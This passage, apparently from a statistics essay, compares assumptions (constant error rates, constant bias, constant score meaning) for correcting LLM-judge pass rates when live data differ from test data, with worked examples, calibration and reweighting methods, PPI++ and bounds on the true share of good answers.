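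Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) provide broader but less direct evidence in *Reliability without Validity*, which tests 21 judge models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records experts' preferences between two responses, JudgeBench records which response is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen response with a rejected one. The abstract reports that judges moved up to 14 places in the rankings between benchmarks, but the detailed results show Llama 3.3 70B moving 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench.

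Agreement with the labels is more informative than rankings, which exaggerate the instability because the judges were so close together on MT-Bench that small differences could move a model several places. Llama agreed with 89.2% of the labels on RewardBench and 66.4% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity, but these two figures are enough to rule out constant error rates for this judge. The better response on RewardBench was equally likely to come first or second, so 89.2% is the unweighted average of Llama's accuracy in the two positions. Neither accuracy can exceed 100%, so neither can be below 78.4%. If both accuracies had carried over to JudgeBench, agreement there would have been at least 78.4%, whatever the mix of labels.

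Difficulty probably explains part of the fall. When the two responses swapped places, Llama changed its verdict in 7.7% of MT-Bench cases and 25.3% of JudgeBench cases, and seven of the sixteen judges tested this way changed theirs at least one and a half times as often on the harder benchmark. But the labels on the three benchmarks also record different things, which may explain some of the fall. Few companies will see a shift as large as the one between these benchmarks, and the best judges performed well despite it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, agreed with 94.3% of the labels on RewardBench and 95.6% on JudgeBench. Some features of style also matter less than people feared. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011, though the test used only one set of instructions.

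### Correcting within groups

Defenders of the method can reply that error rates need to be constant only among similar cases. If the rates depend on a feature such as an answer's subject or length, one can group the answers by that feature, measure the rates in each group, correct each group's live scores with its own rates, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the live data. Lee and colleagues propose this as an extension, and Edwards and colleagues recommend the same in epidemiology.

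Suppose half of the company's good test answers were about billing and half about technical problems, and the bad answers were split the same way. Technical questions then become 80% of live traffic.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of live answers | Live pass rate | Corrected share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.95 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Technical | 0.85 | 0.55 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.13 |

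Over the whole test, the evaluator still passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, and its overall live pass rate is still 0.48. Correcting with these pooled rates gives an estimate of 30% good answers, while correcting each group separately gives 16%. The evaluator misses so many mistakes in technical answers that it passes them more often than billing answers, even though far fewer of them are good.

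This makes the company's estimate less precise. The company now has to estimate four error rates from the same 1,000 labels, and most of the live traffic falls in the group where J is only 0.40. Even with unlimited live scores, the margin of error grows from 5.4 points either way to about 12. Every group also needs enough labelled good answers and enough labelled bad ones, which is hard for a topic that was rare in the test and impossible for one that was absent.

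Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that using pooled error rates causes little bias when the validation cases are a simple random sample of the target population, even if error rates vary between groups. Otherwise, the correction has to include the features, as it does for a company whose labels all come from an earlier test.

Grouping also works only for features that the company can observe in live answers, such as subject and length. The company cannot directly group answers by whether their mistakes are blatant or subtle, because an expert would first have to establish that each answer is wrong. It can group by a stand-in, such as question difficulty, but must then assume that the mix of blatant and subtle mistakes among equally difficult questions stays the same between testing and deployment. If that assumption seems too strong, the company can allow the error rates to drift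 by a bounded amount and accept a range instead of a single figure.

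## Constant score meaning: reusing the map from score to truth

Score meaning is constant when the distribution of Y given S is the same in deployment as under test conditions. For a pass/fail evaluator, this fixes the shares of good answers among the passes and among the fails. In the company's test, 540 of the 660 passes were good (0.818), as were 60 of the 340 fails (0.176). The evaluator passes 48% of live answers and fails 52%, so

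θ_D = 0.48 × 0.818 + 0.52 × 0.176 = 0.484

If the assumption holds, 48.4% of the live answers are good. The mean score fell by 18 points, but the estimated share of good answers fell by less than 12, because a failed answer's chance of being good is only 0.64 lower than a passed answer's.

To estimate a mean, the company needs only a weaker form of the assumption, that the average true label at each score stays the same. When labels are just good or bad, the two forms are equivalent. With ratings, the weaker form can hold when the full assumption fails. For example, the true ratings of outputs that score 4 might change from an even mix of 3s and 4s to an even mix of 2s and 5s, both of which average 3.5. The estimated mean would still be right, but an estimate of how many outputs are very bad would be wrong.

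The assumption suits changes that act only through the features the evaluator reacts to. Suppose the evaluator passes answers that cite a help page and fails those that don't, and live customers ask more often about topics that no help page covers. The assistant then cites less often and the mean score falls, but both the answers that cite a page and those that don't could be as reliable as before. The assumption also holds if a team picks cases by score alone.

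The company can't detect from the live scores that this assumption is false. Any mean score between 0 and 1 gives an estimate between 0.176 and 0.818, never an impossible value such as the negative share that inverting error rates can produce. If every live answer were bad and the evaluator kept its measured error rates, it would pass 30% of them, and the company would conclude that 37% were good.

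The estimate is also precise, because the formula doesn't divide by J. With 1,000 live answers, the margin is about 3.2 points either way, compared with 7.5 for the inversion using the same labels. With unlimited live answers, it would be 2.5 points. These margins cover only sampling noise.

### Numerical scores and added features

With numerical scores, a calibration map, f(s), replaces the two shares. It gives the average truth among outputs with score s. The company would fit the map to the test data, apply it to every live score and average the results. If a judge reports the probability that an answer is correct, its scores are calibrated when about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise at other scores. If they are not calibrated, the company can fit a map in several ways. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting map that never decreases as the score rises.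 Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, and temperature scaling uses one parameter to move all the probabilities towards or away from 0.5.

The mean score is no longer enough to determine what share of outputs are good, because the map from score to truth may not be a straight line. Suppose outputs that score 1, 2 and 3 are good 10%, 70% and 80% of the time. A batch in which every output scores 2 is 70% good. A batch split evenly between 1s and 3s has the same mean score but is only 45% good.

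A map can give a correct estimate despite a ceiling on the scale, though sometimes only by luck. The judge that adds one point, up to a maximum of 5, gives a 5 to outputs that deserve either a 4 or a 5. These were equally common in the test, so the map converts a score of 5 to 4.5. That estimate was correct for the live outputs because half deserved a 4 and half deserved a 5, but it would still have been 4.5 if they had all deserved a 5.

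The map can also use other features of a case, written X, such as its length or topic. Suppose 390 of the company's test passes were short answers, of which 90% were good, and 270 were long, of which 70% were good. Together they give the 0.818 above. If 80% of the live passes are long, only 74% of live passes are good, and the estimate for all live answers falls from 48.4% to 44.7% (assuming that length makes no difference among the fails). The company now assumes that truth given score and length is stable, instead of truth given score alone, which allows the mix of lengths to change.

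Researchers have built maps from various features. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) trains regressions that predict human scores from a judge's score and written rationale. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has a model fill in a fixed rubric once per item, then learns from a few human labels how to combine the rubric's dimensions into one score. Language could also be a feature, since *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues) found that evaluators' scores have large biases that depend on the language, so the same score cutoff can produce very different acceptance rates across languages.

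How much harm a poor map does depends on where the labels come from. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) fit such maps to make prediction-powered inference more precise. Their example is a vision model that reads a medical scan but cannot take in the patient's demographic details, which the map can add. Because their labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, a poor map only makes their estimate less precise. The company has no live labels, so any error in the map carries over into its estimate.

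### Reweighting the labelled cases

Instead of fitting a map, the company can reweight its test sample to resemble the live traffic. Passes were 66% of the test and are 48% of live answers, so each labelled pass gets a weight of 0.48/0.66 = 0.727 and each labelled fail gets 0.52/0.34 = 1.529. The weighted share of good answers in the test is then 0.54 × 0.727 + 0.06 × 1.529 = 0.484, the same as before.

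Statisticians call a change in the mix of features covariate shift when the truth given those features stays the same. Under covariate shift, with unlimited data, averaging the map over the new population gives the same answer as averaging the weighted labels from the old one. Ulichney and Coston (2026) prove a general version of this equivalence in *Beyond the Training Distribution* for evaluating a prediction model in a new population, such as a diagnostic model in a new hospital.

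With two scores, the weights come from simple counts. With text, a common method is to train a classifier to tell test cases from live ones. If the classifier gives a test case a probability c of being live, the case's weight is c/(1 − c) times the ratio of test cases to live cases in the classifier's training data. Test cases that closely resemble live traffic therefore count for more.

Both methods need overlap, meaning that every kind of case found in deployment must also occur in the test. Ulichney and Coston require a fixed limit on how many times more common any kind of case can be in the new population than in the old. Suppose a topic made up 1% of the company's 1,000 labelled answers but is half of live traffic. Those ten answers would each get a weight of 50, and the weighted sample would be about as informative as 40 equally weighted answers. If the topic never appeared in the test,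 weighting could not correct for its absence. A fitted map would still return a number for answers on that topic, but only by extrapolating from other topics.

### Combining the map and the weights

Fitting a good map can be hard, and so can estimating good weights. A doubly robust estimator uses both, and stays consistent if either is right:

θ_D ≈ average of f(S, X) over live cases + average of w × (Y − f(S, X)) over labelled test cases

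Here w is the weight. The second term estimates the map's average error in deployment. If the map is right, its errors average zero for every kind of case, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term removes the map's average error.

For example, suppose score meaning is constant in the company's case, so the true share is 0.484. The company could either fit the map from score to truth properly or treat the raw score as the truth.

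| Map | Weights | Average over live cases | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | All equal to 1 | 0.484 | 0.000 | 0.484 |
| Raw score | Correct | 0.480 | +0.004 | 0.484 |
| Raw score | All equal to 1 | 0.480 | −0.060 | 0.420 |

The last row is the estimate from assuming constant bias. It combines the wrong map with the wrong weights, so neither can rescue it.

Guerdan et al. apply this approach to human ratings of chatbot conversations. They want to estimate the average rating that a target group would give to a target set of conversations, but their ratings come from different people, who rated different conversations and sometimes dropped out. They also prompt a language model to rate as a person with given characteristics would, and add these "persona" ratings to the map as a feature.

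The researchers tested the method on partly simulated data, where they knew the true average. One dataset used 1,000 conversations from the PRISM collection, with GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones. Another used 300 conversations from DICES, a collection about chatbot safety, with 25 human ratings each. The labelled DICES conversations each contained one type of harm, while the target conversations contained several. They varied the difference between the two populations, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

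| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, which assumes one population | 0% | 1% |
| Map alone | 2% | 4% |
| Weights alone | 0% | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated in parts | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ only in how they estimate the weights. Dividing one estimated probability by another gave unstable results, while learning the final weight in one step worked much better. Compared with the map alone, the best doubly robust version had much better coverage, with intervals nearly twice as wide, but its estimates were only slightly closer to the truth. On PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, its average error was 0.46 points, compared with 0.83 for the map alone, so either estimate would do for many decisions.

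Guerdan et al. assume that the distribution of ratings is stable given the rater's characteristics and the content of the conversation. They do not test this assumption, and they leave the effects of violating it to future work. Double robustness does not protect against a violation, because the map and the weights both depend on the assumption. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the covariate-shift assumption in their own method cannot be tested directly with the observable data.

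### The same questions in a new style

The map can fail even if customers keep asking the same questions. Suppose the company replaces its assistant. The old one wrote out step-by-step reasoning mainly for good answers, and the evaluator tends to pass answers that include such reasoning. The new assistant includes it in every answer, even the bad ones. As before, 60% of the assistant's answers are good, and the evaluator passes 90% of those. But it now passes 60% of the bad answers instead of 30%.

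The mean score rises from 0.66 to 0.78, and the old map turns this into an estimate of 68% good answers, a false improvement of eight points. The share of good answers among the passes has fallen from 82% to 69%. Fiedler found that Mistral Large treated two models' correct answers to biology questions very differently, which suggests that the danger is real. Fiedler also warns that sharing one calibration between models can even make the worse one look better.

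Reweighting by question would not help, because the questions have not changed and every weight would be 1. The company could instead weight by the full text of each answer. The same answer to the same question should get the same reference label whichever assistant wrote it, so truth given the full text should be very stable. But the new answers may differ so much from the old ones that there is no overlap. Using fewer features makes overlap easier to find, but also makes it less plausible that truth given those features stays the same.

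### Keeping only the features that explain the judge's errors

In *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, an ICML workshop paper, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a set of features between these extremes. They want an interval for each output's true rating rather than an estimate of the mean. They use conformal inference, which Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had applied to judges' ratings in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. The basic method is to measure how far predictions miss the truth on held-out labelled cases, find the distance that covers 90% of the misses, and put that margin around each new prediction. The intervals then contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, if the labelled and new cases come from the same population.

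If the population changes, one can weight the misses to match the new cases. But according to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026), weighted intervals can contain the truth much less often than the stated rate when the weights have no upper limit or must be learned from data.

Noh and colleagues argue that text contains too much information for this kind of matching, so they first reduce each case to a structured summary, Z, intended to explain the judge's errors, and then weight on Z alone. They assume that the truth given Z stays the same. They tested the method on changes in the model being evaluated, in how it produced its responses, and in topic, and report that its coverage was closer to the intended level and more stable than that of other calibration methods. Coverage should be correct if the assumption holds, but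 correct coverage doesn't show that it holds, because wide intervals can contain the truth even when the map has shifted.

For example, *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, uses the intervals as rewards for training a model. As the model learns, its responses drift away from those labelled at the start, so the method re-estimates the weights at every step while keeping the map and the recorded misses fixed. On an artificial task with known rewards, the intervals contained the true reward 93% of the time, against a target of 90%. But they were 0.36 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so their midpoints could all be 0.1 too high without reducing the coverage much. Averaging the midpoints would then overestimate θ_D by 0.1.

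### Testing whether the map carries over

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested the assumption directly. They had 13 judge models state the probability that an answer was correct, using 40 questions from each of eight areas, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization and code. They fitted a map from score to truth on 24 labelled answers from one area and applied it to 24 labelled answers from another. The main experiment used eight small open judges, which gives 448 transfers between areas.

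They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Map | Labels used | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | 24 from another area | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature | 24 from another area | 0.267 | 13% |
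| Platt | 16 from the same area | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the same area | 0.243 | 9% |

The raw probabilities were worse than always predicting 0.5. That probably explains why temperature scaling transferred well, since pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle helps an overconfident judge almost anywhere. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a given score meant the same thing in both areas. The Platt map, which can also shift all the probabilities up or down, made them worse in a third of transfers.

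With only 24 labels per map, some failures must come from noise, and a fifth of the Platt maps came out almost flat. But noise cannot explain all the failures, because 16 labels from the right area worked better than 24 from the wrong one, though part of that advantage may come from learning how often answers in the area are correct. The choice of map mattered more for stronger judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a Platt map from another area made the average Brier score worse by 0.018, while one fitted on 16 local labels improved it by 0.118. The only commercial judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. However, moving from mathematics to summarization is a bigger change than most companies face, and the answers in the study came from two very small models.

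Reweighting did not improve the map on the real transfers, where the Brier score was 0.362 both with and without weights. The procedure itself worked, since it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in an artificial test built so that weighting should help. On the real transfers, the classifier could usually tell the two areas' questions apart perfectly, so there was no overlap for the weights to use. Because all the labelled questions looked about equally unlike the new ones, their weights were nearly equal, and the usual formula put the effective sample size at 23.9 out of 24. A high effective sample size therefore does not prove overlap. Afrin and Shihab stress that the failure of weighting also does not prove that the truth given the question and answer had changed.

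They also tried adjusting the Platt map on the assumption that only the base rate had changed, which is the numerical-score version of constant error rates. The adjusted map's average Brier score was 0.437, worse than the unadjusted map's and slightly worse than the raw scores', though the latter difference was within the margin of error. The adjustment had worked in an artificial test where only the base rate changed, so neither assumption fitted these areas well.

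A map that is wrong about individual answers can still give the right average. Afrin and Shihab describe a judge that scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and both scores are accurate in the first setting. In a second setting the meanings are swapped, so 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and 25% of the high-scoring ones. Every score is now off by 50 percentage points, but the map's estimate that half the answers are correct is still exactly right. The error in the estimated share is never larger than the map's average error, and it can be much smaller when errors at different scores cancel. The high Brier scores therefore matter more to a company that accepts or rejects individual answers by score than to one that only wants to know what share of its answers is good.

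## Why the three assumptions give different answers, and how to choose

The company now has three estimates of the share of good live answers: 42% from constant bias, 30% from constant error rates and 48.4% from constant score meaning. All three use the same test results and the same live mean score of 0.48, and all three have the same form:

θ_D = θ_T + slope × (p_D − p_T)

Under each assumption, the answer is the 60% measured in the test plus a multiple of the change in the mean score. The assumptions differ only in that multiple, which is the number of points true quality changes for each one-point change in the mean score.

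| Assumption | Slope | Estimate if p_D = 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rates | 1/J = 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Constant bias | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Constant score meaning | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

### Three lines through one point

On a graph of the true share against the mean score, each assumption is a straight line through the test result, a mean score of 0.66 and a true share of 0.60. The steepest and shallowest lines move apart by about one point for every point the mean score changes in either direction, so the choice of assumption matters little after a two-point change and a great deal after an 18-point one.

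The three estimates can agree and still be wrong. If only 40% of live answers were good and specificity had dropped to 0.50, the mean score would be 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66, and all three methods would give an estimate of 60%.

For any evaluator that does better than chance, constant bias gives the middle estimate, because its slope is 1. The slope under constant error rates is 1/J, which is at least 1 because J cannot exceed 1. The slope under constant score meaning is the difference between two probabilities, 0.818 and 0.176, so it is at most 1. Constant error rates therefore imply the largest change in quality, whether the mean score rises or falls.

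The steepest and shallowest slopes come from two different regressions on the same test data. Regressing truth on score gives a slope of 0.144/0.2244 = 0.64, the covariance divided by the variance of the score. Regressing score on truth gives 0.144/0.24 = 0.60, which is J, and inverting that line to predict truth from score gives a slope of 1/0.60 = 1.67. The ratio of 0.64 to 1.67 is 0.385, the squared correlation between score and truth. The two slopes are closer together when the evaluator is more accurate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98, the highest and lowest estimates for an 18-point fall in the mean score would be only 1.5 points apart.

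### Why no two assumptions can hold together

If the live answers came from the same population as the test answers, all three assumptions would hold. Once the base rate changes, no two of them can both be true, except for a few extreme evaluators.

The assumptions of constant bias and constant error rates conflict because, by the bias formula above, an imperfect evaluator's bias changes with the base rate when its error rates are fixed.

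For constant bias and constant score meaning, let a be the share of good answers among the passes and b the share among the fails. Wrong passes minus wrong fails is then

bias = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b = (1 − a + b)p − b

If a and b are fixed, θ can change only if p changes, because θ = b + (a − b)p. But a change in p also changes the bias, unless a − b = 1. In that case every pass is good and every fail is bad, so the evaluator is again perfect.

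For constant error rates and constant score meaning, the proof uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (the share of good answers divided by the share of bad ones):

odds among passes = overall odds × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds among fails = overall odds × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In the test, the overall odds that an answer was good were 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A pass from the company's evaluator multiplies those odds by 3, which gives 4.5, or an 81.8% chance that the answer is good. If only 30% of live answers are good, the overall odds are 0.43, and a pass raises them to 1.29, or 56%. A passed answer is now less likely to be good, even though the evaluator's error rates are the same. When the overall odds change and the error rates don't, the odds among passes and among fails can both stay the same only if they are zero or infinite, so that each verdict shows for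 certain whether the answer is good. This requires an evaluator that is always right or always wrong.

Lee and colleagues use Bayes' rule to argue that corrections based on score meaning fail when the base rate changes. They also describe constant bias and constant score meaning as requiring an unchanged base rate. Both points follow only if the error rates are constant. If score meaning is constant instead, a change in the base rate changes the error rates, and corrections based on the old error rates fail. Suppose 81.8% of passes and 17.6% of fails are still good answers, but the pass rate drops to 48%. Sensitivity then falls to 0.81 and specificity rises to 0.83. Inverting the old error rates gives an estimate of 30% good answers, when the true share is 48.4%. If the company's base rate has changed, the proof shows that at least two of the three assumptions are false, but not which ones.

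### PPI++ as a choice of slope

PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, also amounts to choosing a slope. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate a mean as

average label + λ × (mean score of unlabelled cases − mean score of labelled cases)

Here λ is the slope. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the variance is smallest when

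λ = covariance of Y and S / [(1 + n/N) × variance of S]

If unlabelled cases greatly outnumber labelled ones, the best slope for the company's test data is 0.64, the same as the slope under constant score meaning. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the two slopes always match in this situation for pass/fail scores. With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases, the best slope halves to 0.32, because the mean score of the unlabelled cases is also noisy.

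PPI++ assumes that both samples come from the same population, so any difference between their mean scores is due to chance. If the labelled sample happens to contain one percentage point too many passes, it probably also contains about 0.64 points too many good answers, because a pass is 64 points more likely to be good than a fail. Subtracting that amount removes as much of the chance error as the scores allow. Any fixed slope other than 0.64 would also be right on average, but less precise.

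*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compared the precision of the three methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Two language models acted as judges, and a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, served as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with a slope of 1, and 0.76 to 0.96 with inverted error rates. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The usual formula gives intervals about 0.25 wide from the labels alone, so the main advantage of PPI++ here was that it limited how much the poor scores widened the intervals.

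When the populations differ, the slope affects bias as well as precision. If the error rates are constant, the mean score changes by J times the change in true quality, so an estimate with slope λ changes by λ × J times the change in true quality. For the company, λ × J is 0.64 × 0.60, or about 0.38, so a real fall of 30 points would appear as a fall of less than 12. Fiedler shows that, under constant error rates, labels from one system can be reused to evaluate another without bias only if λ = 1/J. With that slope, PPI++ is exactly the Rogan-Gladen formula.

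As the evaluator gets weaker, the slope that minimizes variance approaches 0, while 1/J grows without limit. For Mistral Large marking Gemma 3's biology answers, Fiedler's figures imply a slope of about 0.08 for the first and more than 10 for the second. The automatic choice of λ is therefore unsafe when the labels come from the test and the scores come from deployment. At best, it amounts to assuming constant score meaning. With a slope of 0.32, the company's estimate would be 54%, which none of the three assumptions supports.

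### Choosing by how the data arise

To choose a slope for a new population, the company needs to know what has changed and how. One guide is the direction of causation. Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, give the example of medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, and a disease may be more common in one region or season than another, but the way it produces symptoms is often fairly stable. So it is natural to assume that the distribution of symptoms given the disease stays constant. They call this target shift, and it is the same as assuming constant error rates if the evaluator's score takes the place of the symptoms.

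Under target shift, the company would reweight its test answers by their true labels. Giving each good answer a weight of 0.5 and each bad one a weight of 1.75 reproduces the live pass rate of 48% and implies that 30% of live answers are good. Under constant score meaning, the company would reweight by score instead, which reproduces the same pass rate but implies that 48.4% of live answers are good. Both estimates fit the live scores equally well.

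The medical example only partly applies to automated evaluators. An infection causes a positive test, but an answer's correctness does not cause the evaluator's verdict in the same way, because the evaluator and the human expert both respond to the same text. For the evaluator's error rates to stay constant, whatever makes answers good or bad must keep producing the same kinds of good and bad text. Suppose the assistant looks up company documents and guesses when the search fails. If the search fails more often in deployment, there will be more wrong guesses, but they may look just like the wrong guesses seen during testing, in which case the evaluator would catch the same share of them.

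Lee and colleagues model a similar process, in which the dataset determines how many answers are good and the judge's verdict on each answer then depends on that answer's true label. They acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could also affect the verdict.

Error rates can also change when the judge and prompt stay the same, if the company selects answers by their scores. Suppose it starts withholding a random half of the answers that the evaluator fails, and wants to know what share of the answers customers receive are good. Out of 1,000 answers like those in the test, customers would receive 660 passes and 170 fails. The share of good answers at each score is unchanged, so the map correctly gives 570 good answers out of 830, or 69%. But among the answers customers receive, sensitivity has risen to 0.95 and specificity has fallen to 0.54, so inverting the old rates would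 wrongly give 83%.

The case for a calibration map is strongest when the mix of cases changes in ways the company can observe. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* says the best way to translate a score into an estimate of the truth is to use the average truth among cases with that score. Its proof assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the population of interest, so it supports the map's precision but gives no reason to expect the map to hold in other populations. Noh and colleagues do carry maps between populations, and they rely on describing each case well enough that the relationship between description and truth should stay the same.

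A score alone rarely captures everything about a case that bears on correctness. If refund questions become more common and the assistant often gets them wrong, an answer that passes will be as likely to be correct as before only if the evaluator's verdict already reflects everything the topic reveals about correctness. Otherwise, the map from scores to correctness must also include the topic. Constant bias has no comparable causal argument when scores are pass/fail.

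### When difficulty affects both the truth and the errors

Harder questions can make the assistant more likely to be wrong and the evaluator more likely to misjudge it. Suppose the company's test contained easy and hard questions, and the only change after launch was that hard ones became much more common.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test answers | 60% | 40% |
| Share of live answers | 15% | 85% |
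| Truly good | 80% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.975 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Over the whole test, these figures reproduce the company's original results, including 60% good answers and a mean score of 0.66. They also reproduce the live mean score of 0.48. The true live share of good answers is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 37.5%. Assuming constant error rates gives an estimate 7.5 points too low, assuming constant bias gives one 4.5 points too high, and assuming constant score meaning gives one 10.9 points too high.

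All three assumptions are false here. Sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.72 and specificity from 0.70 to 0.66. The share of good answers among those that passed has fallen from 82% to 56%, and the bias has risen from +0.06 to +0.105. Assuming constant bias gives the closest answer, but only by luck. A similar failure of these assumptions may explain why neither a map nor a base-rate adjustment worked well when Afrin and Shihab moved between subject areas.

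If the company can tell which questions are hard, it can apply any of the three methods to the easy and hard questions separately, average the results using the live shares, and get 37.5%. The methods agree because the pass rate within each group is the same as in the test, 82% on easy questions and 42% on hard ones, and the three lines for each group meet at that point. The company should therefore compare pass rates within groups before choosing an assumption, because the choice matters only for groups whose pass rate has changed.

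Small changes within a group can matter a great deal when the evaluator is weak. On the hard questions, where J is only 0.26, a fall in the pass rate from 42% to 40% would imply a 7.8-point fall in quality if error rates are constant, but only a 0.4-point fall if score meaning is constant.

If the company can't observe difficulty, it can't assume that the true value lies within the range of the three estimates. In the earlier example with billing and technical questions, the live mean score was also 0.48, but only 16% of the answers were good.

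## What the data can and cannot identify

The true value of θ_D may lie outside the range of the three estimates, so the company needs another way to work out which values are consistent with its live scores. It can start with no assumptions, add them one at a time, and note after each one which values of θ_D remain possible, which are called the identified set.

Without any assumptions, a mean score of 0.48 is compatible with any share of the live answers being good. All the live answers could be bad, with the evaluator wrongly passing 48% of them, or all could be good, with the evaluator wrongly failing 52%. Assuming that the evaluator does better than chance doesn't narrow the range. If every live answer is bad, the scores contain no information about how the evaluator would treat a good one, so the assumption could still hold.

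### Limiting how often the evaluator is wrong

In the test, the evaluator disagreed with the experts on 180 of 1,000 answers, or 18%. Suppose the company believes that the evaluator is wrong no more often than this in deployment. Only wrong scores can make the mean score differ from the true share, so the two are at most 0.18 apart, and θ_D lies between 0.30 and 0.66. It is 0.30 if the evaluator is wrong on 18% of answers and every mistake is a wrong pass, and 0.66 if every mistake is a wrong fail.

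This assumption contradicts the assumption that the evaluator's error rates on good and bad answers stay constant. If those rates hold and 30% of live answers are good, the evaluator wrongly passes 210 answers in 1,000 and wrongly fails 30, so it is wrong 24% of the time. That is more often than in the test because the evaluator makes more mistakes on bad answers, which have become more common. The estimate of 30% falls on the edge of the range by coincidence. A cap of 24% would widen the range to 0.24–0.72, but this would still exclude the true value of 16% in the earlier example with billing and technical questions, where the evaluator was wrong on about 35% of answers.

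### Letting the error rates drift

The company could instead allow sensitivity and specificity to differ from their test values by at most δ each. With δ = 0.05, sensitivity lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. The lowest possible θ_D combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, because an evaluator that passes more of everything needs fewer good answers to reach a 48% pass rate:

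(0.48 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.60 = 0.217

The highest combines a sensitivity of 0.85 with a specificity of 0.75, which gives 0.23/0.60 = 0.383.

| Largest drift allowed in each rate | Range for θ_D |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.02 | 0.267 to 0.333 |
| 0.05 | 0.217 to 0.383 |
| 0.10 | 0.133 to 0.467 |

The width of the range is 2δ/J, as long as both ends stay between 0 and 1. If sensitivity rises by δ and specificity falls by δ, the mean score rises by δ regardless of the answers' quality. The mean score changes by J points for each point of true quality, so a shift of δ in the score looks like a shift of δ/J in quality. With J at 0.60, a drift of five points makes the range 17 points wide. With J at 0.30, the range would be 33 points wide. With J at 0.09, as for Mistral Large on Gemma 3's biology answers, the formula gives 111 points, which is more than the whole scale.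 Sampling noise would widen each range.

The company can also run this calculation backwards, as a simple sensitivity analysis, to find how much drift would overturn a conclusion. At least one of the two rates must have moved by 12 points or more for half the live answers to be good, and by 18 or more for quality to be unchanged at 60%. A 12-point shift might be large if the same assistant is still answering similar questions. But Mistral Large's sensitivity in biology differed by 24 points between two models' responses, so a company that has replaced its assistant should not rely on drift staying below 12 points.

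The cap on total mistakes and the limit on drift can't be combined to get a narrower range, because they conflict at the observed mean score. If sensitivity is at most 0.95 and specificity at most 0.75, a mean score of 0.48 implies that the evaluator is wrong at least 18.4% of the time, just over the 18% cap. The company must give up at least one of these assumptions, even though each seems cautious by itself.

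### Faulty tests in a programming benchmark

Program tests allow a similar calculation. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniCode*, present a benchmark in which language models write new programming problems and the tests for them. Some of the problems are bound to be faulty. If a share α of them are, and programs pass the faulty ones at a rate q, then

p = (1 − α)θ + αq

where θ is the accuracy on sound problems. The bias is α(q − θ), so it can never exceed α in either direction. In the paper's example, α is 0.06, θ is 0.80 and q is 0.50, which gives a mean score of 0.782.

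If an evaluator knows only that the mean score is 0.782 and that α is at most 0.06, θ could be anywhere from (0.782 − 0.06)/0.94 = 0.768, if programs always pass the faulty problems, to 0.782/0.94 = 0.832, if they never do. The paper's formula for the upper bound mistakenly uses the smallest possible α instead of the largest. When α could be zero, that formula gives an upper bound of 0.782, which excludes the paper's true value of 0.80.

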